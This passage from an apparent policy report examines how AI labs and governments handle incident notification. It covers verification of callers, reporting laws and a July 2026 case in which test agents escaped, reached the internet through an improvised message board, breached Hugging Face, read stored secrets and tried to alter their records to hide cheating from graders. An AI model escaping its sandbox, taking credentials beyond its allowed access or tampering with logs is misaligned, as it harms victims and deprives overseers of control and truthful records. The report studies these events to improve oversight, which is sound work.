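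When the agency makes the call, the lab follows the same steps in reverse. It can also test the warning without relying on the caller. If somebody claiming to be from the FBI says that a lab's addresses are attacking a hospital, the lab can search its logs. If the logs show the attack, the warning is true whoever made the call. The lab can then stop its model without waiting to verify the caller, but it still shouldn't send them its logs.

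### Speed and certainty

Companies that receive emergency data requests risk leaking a customer's data to a criminal if they respond too quickly, and delaying help to someone in danger if they respond too slowly. The FBI noted that criminals rely on the urgency of these requests to rush reviewers past their checks. But stricter checks could lead to deaths if they slowed genuine requests. Allison Nixon of the security firm Unit 221B told Bloomberg that company staff had quietly saved lives because the law let them respond rapidly.

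An escalation channel can avoid most of this dilemma by separating the warning from the actions that follow it. The officer should accept every warning immediately, because listening and taking notes are harmless even if the caller is lying. Neither side should expose data or shut down systems based only on an unverified call.

| | On an unverified warning | Only after verification |
|---|---|---|
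| Agency | Log it, wake specialists, compare it with other reports | Share what other agencies know, ask a third company to disconnect servers |
| Lab | Log it, search its own systems, stop the deletion of logs | Send logs, name customers, shut down a service at the caller's request |

Warning the victim falls between the two columns. An officer with an unverified report could call the affected company and ask it to look for strange logins, without telling it to disconnect or delete anything. The company has no code sheet to check the caller's identity and has good reason to suspect fraud, so the officer should invite it to call back on the agency's published number.

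Five minutes of checking is a small part of the 3 a.m. incident, which lasts 7 hours 5 minutes even with a good channel. Rejecting genuine callers is a more serious problem. Suppose one genuine lab call in ten fails the callback because a number is out of date, and one in ten fails the code check because the sheet is locked away. If these failures are unrelated, an agency that requires both checks rejects 19% of genuine calls, while one that accepts either rejects 1%. If an impostor has one chance in a hundred of beating each check, accepting either lets in about 2% of impostors, and requiring both lets in one in 10,000. An agency could therefore reasonably start helping after one successful check and require both before asking anyone to take servers offline.

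An impostor can use a harmless request to make a later one seem familiar. Donahue told Krebs on Security that a criminal might first ask a company to freeze an account, which reveals no data, and return days later to ask for the money. If a lab agrees to preserve its logs for an unverified caller, it should do so for its own protection and verify the caller in full the next time.

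## 2023 to spring 2026: AI developers' promises and legal duties to notify governments

Callbacks and code sheets help only if a company decides to call, and at the start of 2023 American law left that decision to AI developers. In July, several leading developers promised the US government that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations. In October, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results and to say who held the model weights, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Both measures covered routine disclosure, and neither gave companies an emergency contact.

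### Proposals for telling the government

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI developers share different information with different recipients. Only the government would receive details of how a company trains its models and which models it plans to train next. The government, independent experts and other developers would all receive information about risks, safeguards and incidents, including near misses. A developer would receive its rivals' information only if it contributed its own, which gives companies a reason to join. But a company could share routine test results, withhold a bad incident and still receive everything.

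They also wanted the government recipient to be able to keep secrets, understand the reports, act on them and stay impartial, but acknowledged that governments would need time to develop all of these abilities. In the United States, CAISI's staff know the models, but CISA and the FBI have staff on duty overnight.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a reporting system modeled on the way security researchers report software flaws. A dual-use capability is one that could do serious harm as well as good, such as finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. Anyone who discovered one in a model would tell a US government coordinator, who would pass important reports to "defender" agencies so they could prepare before the capability became public. Congress would choose the coordinator. Each kind of risk would have a lead agency,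 because no agency was clearly responsible for newer dangers such as models that deceive their developers.

O'Brien and colleagues worried about too many reports as well as too few. If the law defines a dangerous capability vaguely, companies may report everything to avoid liability and overwhelm the coordinator. They cite CyberTipline, the American clearing house for reports of online child abuse, which has had trouble managing what it receives. Companies may also stay silent if they fear that the law doesn't protect a report. Going through a coordinator adds a step, and the delay is tolerable for a capability that a lab finds months before release but harmful during an attack.

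Ortega's proposal came closest to an escalation channel. Companies and a government agency would each name points of contact for incidents. Companies would report by calling a telephone line open at all hours or by emailing a standard form to an address that is always monitored. The first notice would be due immediately, and no later than 24 hours after the company discovered the incident. It would describe what led to the incident, its effects and what the company had done so far.

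Ortega would have each company write a "national security case" before releasing a model, setting out claim by claim why the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakens one of the claims would count as an incident. Checking an event against a written claim is easier than applying a broader test, such as whether the event "could plausibly" cause serious harm, because that test may require staff on call at night to judge a threat to a water plant without a water expert.

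Ortega described a hypothetical case. A company discovers that someone has used its model to write spear-phishing emails (fraudulent messages tailored to particular people) to electricity grid staff. The company's national security case had claimed that the model's safeguards would resist such misuse. Six hours after the discovery, the company calls the emergency line, describes the attack, shares what it knows about the attacker, and explains that it has blocked the attacker's access. The agency warns the grid company, checks that the attack has not yet succeeded, and gives the attacker's IP addresses to the police. Twenty days later, the agency begins an investigation with access to the company's logs, finds the technique that bypassed the safeguards, and orders AI companies to test for it.

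The company calls 18 hours before its deadline, but only after spending six hours studying the attacker's requests and checking them against its national security case. A grid employee could have opened one of the emails during those six hours. The grid company didn't need that analysis to warn its staff, so a call in the first ten minutes, with the details to follow, would have been better.

The proposal has two other weaknesses. A company that makes fewer claims will have fewer incidents to report, so Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release. The proposal also covers only publicly released models, although Ortega notes that it could in principle extend to internal use. The models that broke into real organisations in the summer of 2026 escaped from testing environments.

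### What companies promised

The agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025 covers three kinds of information. The first is flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). The second is threats to models, including who is trying to steal or manipulate them and how. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as helping with biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human direction. Recipients may use the information only for nine listed safety purposes.

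The agreement helps members prepare for incidents more than respond to them, since its listed use for incident response is to improve plans in advance. An attack by an escaped model on another company fits only loosely into the three categories. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. It reported that the first year had led to concrete security improvements at member firms, but published little that would let outsiders verify this.

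Companies' individual promises to governments also mostly concerned capabilities. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reviewed eight companies in 2025. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than its second level of protection. Google DeepMind said it aimed to tell the appropriate authorities if a model crossed one of its danger thresholds and posed an unmitigated risk to public safety. The institute found no comparable commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI, and no published framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five. A company usually learns that a model has crossed a threshold from planned tests, so it can notify the government during office hours.

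Only the Chinese developer Z.ai described something like an escalation channel. It told the institute that it had a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster, and points of contact at government agencies with a 24-hour communication protocol for each kind of risk. It also said it had run at least one live emergency drill in the past year. These survey answers are self-reported, but they suggest that a lab smaller than OpenAI or Google can maintain such an arrangement. OpenAI told the institute that it had on-call rotations and thresholds for escalating an incident, but its published answer did not mention government contacts.

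*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The criteria included how firmly a company commits to sharing information with governments and other companies, and its escalation procedure for incidents. The table shows some of the scores.

| Company | Sharing with governments and peers | Escalation procedure |
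|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 50% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 90% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 10% or less |
| OpenAI | 10% | Not given in the summary |
| Nvidia | Not given in the summary | 75% |

Nvidia earned its score by promising regular safety drills. Seven of the 12 companies scored 25% or less on sharing, often because they wrote only that they "may" or "aim to" tell someone. The scores measure written commitments, so a company with a vague policy could still staff its overnight desk well.

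Companies can also weaken their written promises. In February 2025, xAI's policy committed the company to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies. Stelling and colleagues found that the August version changed this to "we may notify" them, and could find no public explanation for the change. The new wording is hard to violate because it leaves notification to the company's discretion.

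### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned some of these promises into legal duties. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff from the testing nonprofit METR, explains that large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a safety framework and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. A large developer that promises in its framework to notify the government must therefore do so, which gives its lawyers a reason to write that it "may" notify instead. xAI had made its change before California's governor signed the law.

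SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar requirement with a shorter deadline. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that decline to sign it, such as Meta, must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026. China's 2023 rules on generative AI and synthetic media also require reports to the authorities, but they are mainly about unlawful content.

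| Rule | Who must tell whom | About what | By when | Clock starts when | Must anyone answer at night? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, general duty | Frontier developers tell California's Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen weights; a catastrophic risk that has come true; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | No |
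| SB 53, urgent duty | Frontier developers tell a suitable authority, such as the police | A critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the risk | No |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier developers tell New York State | Broadly the same incidents as SB 53 | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident | No |
| EU code | Signatories tell the European AI Office | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | No |
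| EU code | As above | Serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights | 5 days | As above | No |
| EU code | As above | A death | 10 days | As above | No |
| EU code | As above | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | As above | No |
| China's 2023 rules | Providers tell the internet regulator and other authorities | Unlawful content and users' misuse | No fixed limit | Not defined | No |

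In the example, a lab's engineer realised at 03:00 on a Sunday that its model had broken into another firm's server. Nobody was hurt, so California would require a report only if the model had deceived the lab to get around its controls, and that report would be due 15 days later, by 03:00 on a Monday. New York's rule would make a report due on Wednesday. The EU code would probably treat the break-in as a serious breach and set the deadline on Friday. The other firm's administrator had removed the model's program by 04:15 on Sunday. These deadlines give governments a record of incidents, but they are too long to bring help while one is happening.

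The rules differ more for stolen weights. A company that signed the EU code has five days to report the theft. California requires a report only when unauthorised access to the weights has led to death or injury, by which time the thief may have had the model for months. To recover the copy or warn likely targets, an agency would need to hear about the theft on the first night.

The EU's reporting deadline starts to run only when a lab learns that its model was involved in an incident. If an attacker uses the model against a power company, a lab that keeps poor logs may never find out. The code has stronger rules on follow-up, requiring updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, a final report within 60 days after that, and records that last at least five years.

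California's urgent reporting duty lets the developer choose which authority to notify, so the engineer still has to work out whom to call. For other reports, the state offers a web portal. The Office of Emergency Services' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page provides a link and a QR code, which members of the public can also use. It gives no telephone number, whereas the nuclear regulator put a direct line in every control room.

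Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a company reported on time. The reporting section of SB 53, as the legal research service Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires the portal to collect the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The deadline runs from the date of discovery, which is not on that list. The state can ask for more than the law requires, and should ask for the discovery date first.

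The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary without company names. The office or the state's attorney general may send reports to the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and national security, but they are not required to and have no deadline. Unless the lab calls directly, a national security agency could therefore learn of an incident at a San Francisco lab weeks later, or not at all. The office may also let companies comply with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of its own. The federal government began building its own arrangements only in June 2026.

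### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school. Reporters then learned that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

OpenAI confirmed this. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers had considered referring it to the police. They banned the user but did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required for a referral. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees debated the matter. A lawsuit that British Columbia filed in September 2026 alleges that company leaders overruled safety staff who recommended calling the police.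 The Canadian police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, a news item circulated by MCAC, a Maryland police information centre.

OpenAI had changed its criteria several months before the letter, because a person planning violence may not tell a chatbot the target, means and date. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new criteria. She also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public, even though it had a system for spotting banned users who return.

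It is uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the attack. US prosecutors, who charged an alleged accomplice in October, say the messages about preparing it date from November 2025, so OpenAI's reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent in June. But police had visited the household that spring over the attacker's mental health, and had earlier seized guns from the home. They later returned the guns, about a month before the shooting according to a relative who spoke to The Globe and Mail. If that timing is right, a referral might have counted against returning them.

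The Logic reported that Canada's federal government threatened to legislate unless OpenAI changed its practices. O'Leary's letter promised contacts with Canadian police forces, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed in a meeting with Solomon to set up a direct point of contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Altman also agreed to review accounts that the company had flagged earlier and refer any that met the new criteria. DW later reported that OpenAI said it had created the point of contact.

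O'Leary described the contacts as a way for OpenAI to pass on information quickly once it has decided to make a referral. The letter does not specify hours, a response time or any arrangement for police to reach OpenAI. The change to the referral criteria was more important, because a contact of this kind would have made no difference in June 2025, when OpenAI's staff could have found a police number within minutes but decided not to contact police.

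Investigators are still trying to establish who at OpenAI knew what and when. The Canadian Press reported in October 2026 that OpenAI was contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the attack. If the company had given an outsider a digital fingerprint of its decision log in June 2025, investigators could at least be sure that nobody had altered the log since.

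SB 53 would probably not have required a call even if it had been in force, because it covers incidents in which models cause harm or evade control, and this case involved a person who had talked to a chatbot. The law protects some California employees who report a danger directly to the authorities, but only for catastrophic risks and breaches of the law. An employee who disagreed with a decision about one violent user could not rely on it.

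### Whether notice should be compulsory

Few people now argue that all notice should be voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum accepts mandatory reporting for a narrow list of defined events, but wants near misses and early warnings shared through voluntary channels. It mainly argues that companies share less when they fear that the information will lead to a penalty or lawsuit, or help a competitor. It also argues that vague reporting duties produce so many reports that officials overlook the serious ones.

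Events in the summer of 2026 give some support to the argument about volume. If models escaped from labs' tests a thousand times in three months, as many researchers at the labs think possible, a duty to phone in each escape would have meant about 11 calls a day. A desk with one or two officers, planned for two calls a day, could not have handled that many. But the labs could have reported minor escapes on a weekly form and phoned only when a model reached someone else's systems.

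Companies also have a privacy argument, which O'Leary made in her letter. Suppose a company's reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year with violent content, and ten of the users will go on to attack someone. Under a strict rule that requires a target, a weapon and a date, the company might refer 100 accounts and catch two of the ten. Referring every account would catch all ten, but it would also report to the police 9,990 people who would have hurt nobody. Whether a company or a legislature sets the threshold, lowering it to catch more attackers also puts more innocent people under investigation.

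The privacy argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the lab's own model. A report that a model has broken into a server doesn't have to reveal any user's conversations, and a false alarm might take up an hour of a duty officer's time. A legislature could reasonably make the duty to report model incidents much broader than the duty to report users.

The best argument for a legal duty to report is that companies otherwise set their own thresholds and can change them at any time. OpenAI had loosened its threshold before the Tumbler Ridge attack, but it agreed to apply the new one to older cases only after the attack, when Solomon asked. xAI turned a promise into an option, and nobody outside the company could block the change. A company that reports its failures also suffers embarrassment that its silent rivals avoid, and requiring all of them to report removes that disadvantage.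 Kolt and colleagues expected mandatory reporting of safety tests to put the most pressure on the least cautious developers.

Companies don't always notify the government when the law requires it. Intercontinental Exchange had a duty to notify its regulator of an intrusion immediately, but didn't do so during the four days it spent deciding that the impact was negligible. It paid $10 million, ten times California's maximum fine for one violation by a company with at least $500 million in revenue. That maximum is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so the threat of a lawsuit or a damaged reputation probably matters more.

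California keeps a developer's report from the public and lets the developer amend it as it learns more, but the law does not include the assurance that American bank regulators gave about mistaken reports. A cautious lawyer can therefore still advise a lab to investigate for two weeks and report on the fifteenth day.

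## July 2026: The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and its disputed timeline

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, a day after it had connected its test with the break-in. That is much faster than the 15 days California allows for most incident reports. But OpenAI had taken nine days to make the connection, and nobody has published a time at which it told a government agency.

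### The timeline

The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August is the fullest account and the source of most dates in the table below. Times are in UTC, seven hours ahead of San Francisco in summer.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Sat 27 June | An alert leads on-call staff to the test, and they advise that it can continue | OpenAI and its advisers |
| Sun 5 July, 19:50 | OpenAI opens a security incident over the models' activity on an internal server | OpenAI and its advisers |
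| Mon 6 July | OpenAI reports a flaw in the server's software to its maker, JFrog | JFrog |
| Sat 11 July, 16:07 | The models run their first command on Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face |
| Mon 13 July | The intrusion ends | Hugging Face |
| Thu 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice about the attack | Anyone |
| Fri 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data | Hugging Face |
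| Sun 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring software raises an alert about activity on its own network | OpenAI and its advisers |
| Sun 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test runs | OpenAI and its advisers |
| Mon 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and the two companies find that they are investigating the same incident | Hugging Face |
| Tue 21 July | OpenAI announces its models' role | Anyone |
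| Thu 23 July | A White House official says that the president's science adviser has had a briefing | The White House |

As with Heartbleed, the discovery dates are the weaker evidence because they rest on OpenAI's own records, which it had the security firm CrowdStrike help validate.

The alert came 7 days, 19 hours and 56 minutes after the first command on Hugging Face's systems, and the first stops came 5 hours and 34 minutes later. By then the intrusion had been over for six days. Hugging Face had detected and ended it without OpenAI's help.

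The alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, and the first stops came at 10:37. OpenAI hasn't explained what its staff did in between. The delay did harm, because at 14:43 the models were reading 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's cloud systems. These secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, and the intrusion began on a Saturday. That may be chance, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attacker spreading through its systems over a weekend. It lists better alerting among the repairs, so that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

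OpenAI's report ends with a table of 69 events, nearly all timed to the minute, but none of them is a notice to anyone. The two contacts with Hugging Face appear only in the text, without times, so OpenAI could have told the victim anywhere from 12 to 36 hours after the alert. OpenAI titled the table "key technical events", which explains the omission, but it published no matching list of calls. The models had also used accounts belonging to customers of other services. In a 28 July update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) counted four such accounts on four services and promised to keep notifying the owners, but it gave no dates for those notices either.

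### When OpenAI knew

A reporting deadline that runs from awareness needs a date for it, and OpenAI's report contains at least five candidates.

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | Compared with the first command at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team had seen an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission | 46 days before |
| 27 June | On-call staff had traced suspicious activity to the test and found the message board | 14 days before |
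| 5 July | Responders had found that somebody had taken administrator control of an internal server | 6 days before |
| 19 July | Monitoring software had flagged new activity on the internal network | 8 days after |
| 20 July | Hugging Face had recognised the stolen credentials | 9 days after |

Staff at OpenAI already knew in June that models were getting around their limits, although the company can fairly say that nobody could have known then about an attack that had not happened yet. A rule that counted from what staff knew would have set a much earlier deadline. The EU's code of practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Notice would have been due on 25 July if those days were counted from 20 July, but at 19:50 on 10 July if they were counted from the moment OpenAI opened its incident on 5 July. The earlier deadline fell about 20 hours before the first command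 ran on Hugging Face's systems. It is arguable whether control of one internal server is a serious enough breach for the five-day limit to apply.

On-call staff had identified the message board on 27 June, yet OpenAI wrote that its existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" on 5 and 6 July. Information had similarly failed to reach the right people at Intercontinental Exchange in 2021. OpenAI repaired the server and, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), believed the problem was solved. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and successful internet access followed just after midnight UTC.

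OpenAI has since conceded part of this, saying that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

More early signals have emerged since August. Nolan (2026) reported in September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, that employees had known for weeks, and that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story. OpenAI's technical report, published about a week before that story, does not mention the wiki. Then CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, cited researchers who had found agents probing Hugging Face for vulnerabilities as early as May. OpenAI had already reported that agents used exposed Hugging Face accounts that month, but said it had no evidence linking this to the July attack.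 If the incident starts with the misuse of those accounts on 26 May, Hugging Face waited up to 55 days to hear from OpenAI instead of nine.

### Where the accounts conflict

In the week of the announcement, Reuters published the first detailed account from people outside OpenAI's press office. Its sources said OpenAI had not noticed the hacking until well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had been alerted. OpenAI replied that the story contained several inaccuracies but did not name any when asked, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Five weeks later, OpenAI's own report confirmed the delay, and Fortune (2026) noted that the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

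Some of the remaining conflicts come from paraphrasing. Fox Business reported that OpenAI realised on 16 July, after Hugging Face's notice, that its agent was the source. Security Affairs quotes the original *Reuters* report, in which two people said that OpenAI realised this only "after Thursday, July 16", which is consistent with 20 July. A reader who saw only the Fox Business paraphrase would think that OpenAI had stayed silent for five days. The same kind of error put a false time for American 77 into two agencies' records after September 11.

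The first contact between the companies has three dates:

- 16 July, in a timeline from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*;
- 17 July, in OpenAI's technical report;
- 20 July, according to four people who spoke to Reuters, including Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf.

The first two may be the same message, because a message sent after 5 p.m. on 16 July in San Francisco is dated 17 July in UTC. The third probably refers to the first conversation about OpenAI's responsibility, since in Security Affairs' quotation the companies didn't speak "about it" until around 20 July. Wolf may not have heard about a customer's query, or may not have counted it. Hugging Face could resolve this by publishing the message with its time of arrival.

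The accounts of what prompted OpenAI to investigate are harder to reconcile. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, which summarises Reuters, Hugging Face's notice led OpenAI to suspect its own agent, and staff found the evidence in internal logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July. In OpenAI's account, nobody suspected anything on 17 July, an alert that seemed unrelated arrived two days later, and the connection emerged on 20 July only because Hugging Face recognised the credentials OpenAI had found.

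If OpenAI's staff suspected their own models on 17 July, the company asked the victim about the safety of its own data but did not raise the more important question of whether its models were involved. I have seen no public evidence that shows which version is correct, but the staff's internal messages from 16 to 20 July would.

OpenAI's first announcement, on 21 July, described the attack on Hugging Face and then said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to OpenAI's later report, the team had discovered activity on OpenAI's own network, and it learned only from Hugging Face that the same models had attacked anyone else.

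### Who told the government

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to report the attack. In its 16 July notice, the company said it had notified law enforcement agencies, and Reuters' sources named the FBI. It also said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so it probably contacted the FBI between Monday 13 and Thursday 16 July. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had attacked it. The FBI declined to comment to Fox Business.

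The FBI had the victim's report by 16 July at the latest, and by 19 July OpenAI had evidence of models out of control on its own network. The two were connected on 20 July because one company asked another about some credentials. Hugging Face then told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI's report does not say when Hugging Face found that name. If it was before 17 July, Hugging Face already had the name on file when the two companies were in touch that day, and a desk hearing from both could have made the match.

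Neither OpenAI's published accounts nor the letters from Congress show that it told the FBI, CISA or CAISI about the incident, or give a time at which it did. Its report names the outside parties it worked with, including Hugging Face, JFrog, CrowdStrike and its lawyers, but no government agency. OpenAI reported the software flaw to JFrog within about a day of opening its incident on 5 July, so it had a working channel for reporting such flaws.

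Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, is the only official known to have been told of the incident. *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (Rozen, 2026), dated 23 July, cites a White House official who said Kratsios had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. Rozen doesn't report who briefed him or when, so the information could have come from OpenAI before the announcement or from an aide who had read the news.

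Calling the FBI would have been awkward for OpenAI. The bureau already had a complaint from Hugging Face, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, believed there had been no malicious intent. But on 20 July, a lawyer at OpenAI would have seen that reporting the incident meant using a line for victims to name OpenAI as the source of an attack under investigation.

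California's law did not require a report either. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law requires reports of deception by a model only when it occurs outside an evaluation. OpenAI's models had tried during a test to alter their own records to hide their cheating, mostly from automated graders by OpenAI's account. The exemption makes sense for deception that a test sets out to provoke and that stays inside the test, but here it covered models that had left the test environment.

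LawAI, a legal research group, examined the laws of California, New York and Illinois and found it far from clear that the breach would trigger any of them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### The British case

On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute revealed that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real external accounts and services during the institute's own tests. The same day, OpenAI published an account of incidents in outside tests. These details come from a letter to OpenAI released by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), which also mentions a third case at the testing firm Irregular, where a model reached the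 internet after being told it had no access.

In the British case, a government body was running the test, so at least one government knew without any call from a lab, and the institute had to tell OpenAI rather than the other way round. The owners of the external accounts still depended on somebody telling them. The letter gives the date of publication, but not when the institute noticed, when it told OpenAI or when either of them told the owners, so it can't be used to measure any delay. For Hugging Face, the time of the first command is public to the minute, but the time of any official notice is missing.

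### What Congress asked

In a letter dated 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and 28 other House members put 23 numbered questions to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked when and how OpenAI first learned of the incident, and whether it learned before or after Hugging Face. They asked which internal protocols govern notifying company leaders, victims, law enforcement, other developers and government agencies, whether staff had followed those protocols, and whether anyone had given information to an agency. They also asked how many times in the past year a model had acted outside its authorised limits, how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to any government body, and whether CISA knew about the software flaws that the models had found. Finally, they asked OpenAI to publish its logs.

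OpenAI answered on 31 August, a week after the members' deadline. In a second letter, on 2 September, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. OpenAI had pointed to documents already public and had not released the logs. On whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any agency, Casar wrote, "Your response names none." He also found no count of the times models had reached the internet without permission, only a footnote acknowledging earlier cases in May and June. He set a new deadline of 15 September.

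OpenAI may have told an agency even though its reply names none. Companies sometimes keep dealings with the FBI quiet at the bureau's request. But OpenAI could have given the date of the call without disclosing what was said, and doing so would have done it little harm if the call had been prompt.

I have more sympathy with its refusal to publish the logs, which would contain other companies' credentials and perhaps flaws that some users had not yet fixed. An inspector could read them in private, ideally checking them against a digital fingerprint deposited earlier. That check would matter more than usual here because the models had tried to tamper with their records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

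Senator Richard Blumenthal sent more questions in a letter on 9 September (Office of Sen. Blumenthal, 2026). He asked when OpenAI had told its board's Safety and Security Committee about the breaches, a date missing from the technical report. He also asked how the company had failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages its agents had left on public websites over several weeks, and why it had not disclosed the German case when researchers suggested it had known by June.

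### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, to examine what the models had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

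Critics disagreed about how narrow the review was. Blumenthal, citing The New York Times, complained that it covered a single week of data, while Casar wrote that the period ran from 26 June to 13 July. Both descriptions have a basis, because the reviewers listed the longer period as in scope but focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, from Argentina's defence university (UNDEF), reproduces the passage in which they explained their focus on that week. In the same passage, they put OpenAI's investigation and its planned repairs out of scope and said that METR took no payment.

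These limits mean the review cannot settle who knew what. It ends six days before the alert of 19 July, so it leaves out the customer query, the five and a half hours before the first stops and the discovery on 20 July. The period it covers includes the dates of the two earlier alerts, but the reviewers had agreed not to examine how OpenAI investigated or responded. Casar added that the reviewers had supervised access, did not see all of the models' output and could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. The review gives outsiders good evidence of how the agents behaved during the attack, but public information about how the staff behaved comes only from OpenAI and the recollections of Reuters' anonymous sources.

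According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR now wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. Access to models and training data would help explain why models misbehave, but investigators should also ask for alert queues, pager logs and staff messages, which they need to establish when a company knew about an incident.

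### OpenAI's new escalation rules

OpenAI now uses software to monitor its models' written reasoning and actions, and aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page a responder at any hour, who may end the experiment. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

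The pause rule is the best part, because tests no longer keep running while people think. If it had applied to the alert of 19 July, the pause would have been due at 12:33, five hours before the first stops and more than two hours before the models read the 956 secrets. It might not have helped on 27 June, when the alert was genuine and the on-call staff understood roughly what had caused it but judged that the test could go on. Under the new wording, a tired responder could still treat "we know what this is" as "false alarm". The rule should also require a pause when staff know the cause of an alert, if that cause is a model leaving its limits.

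OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company tested the claim on an incident whose course it already knew. It has not published the monitoring's false alarm rate, which will determine whether staff still take pages seriously after six months.

The new protocol also specifies who may make decisions such as pausing a test, isolating a system or approving a restart. It mentions coordinating notices to affected parties "where appropriate" but does not mention telling a government.

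## June to December 2026: What governments and AI companies are setting up

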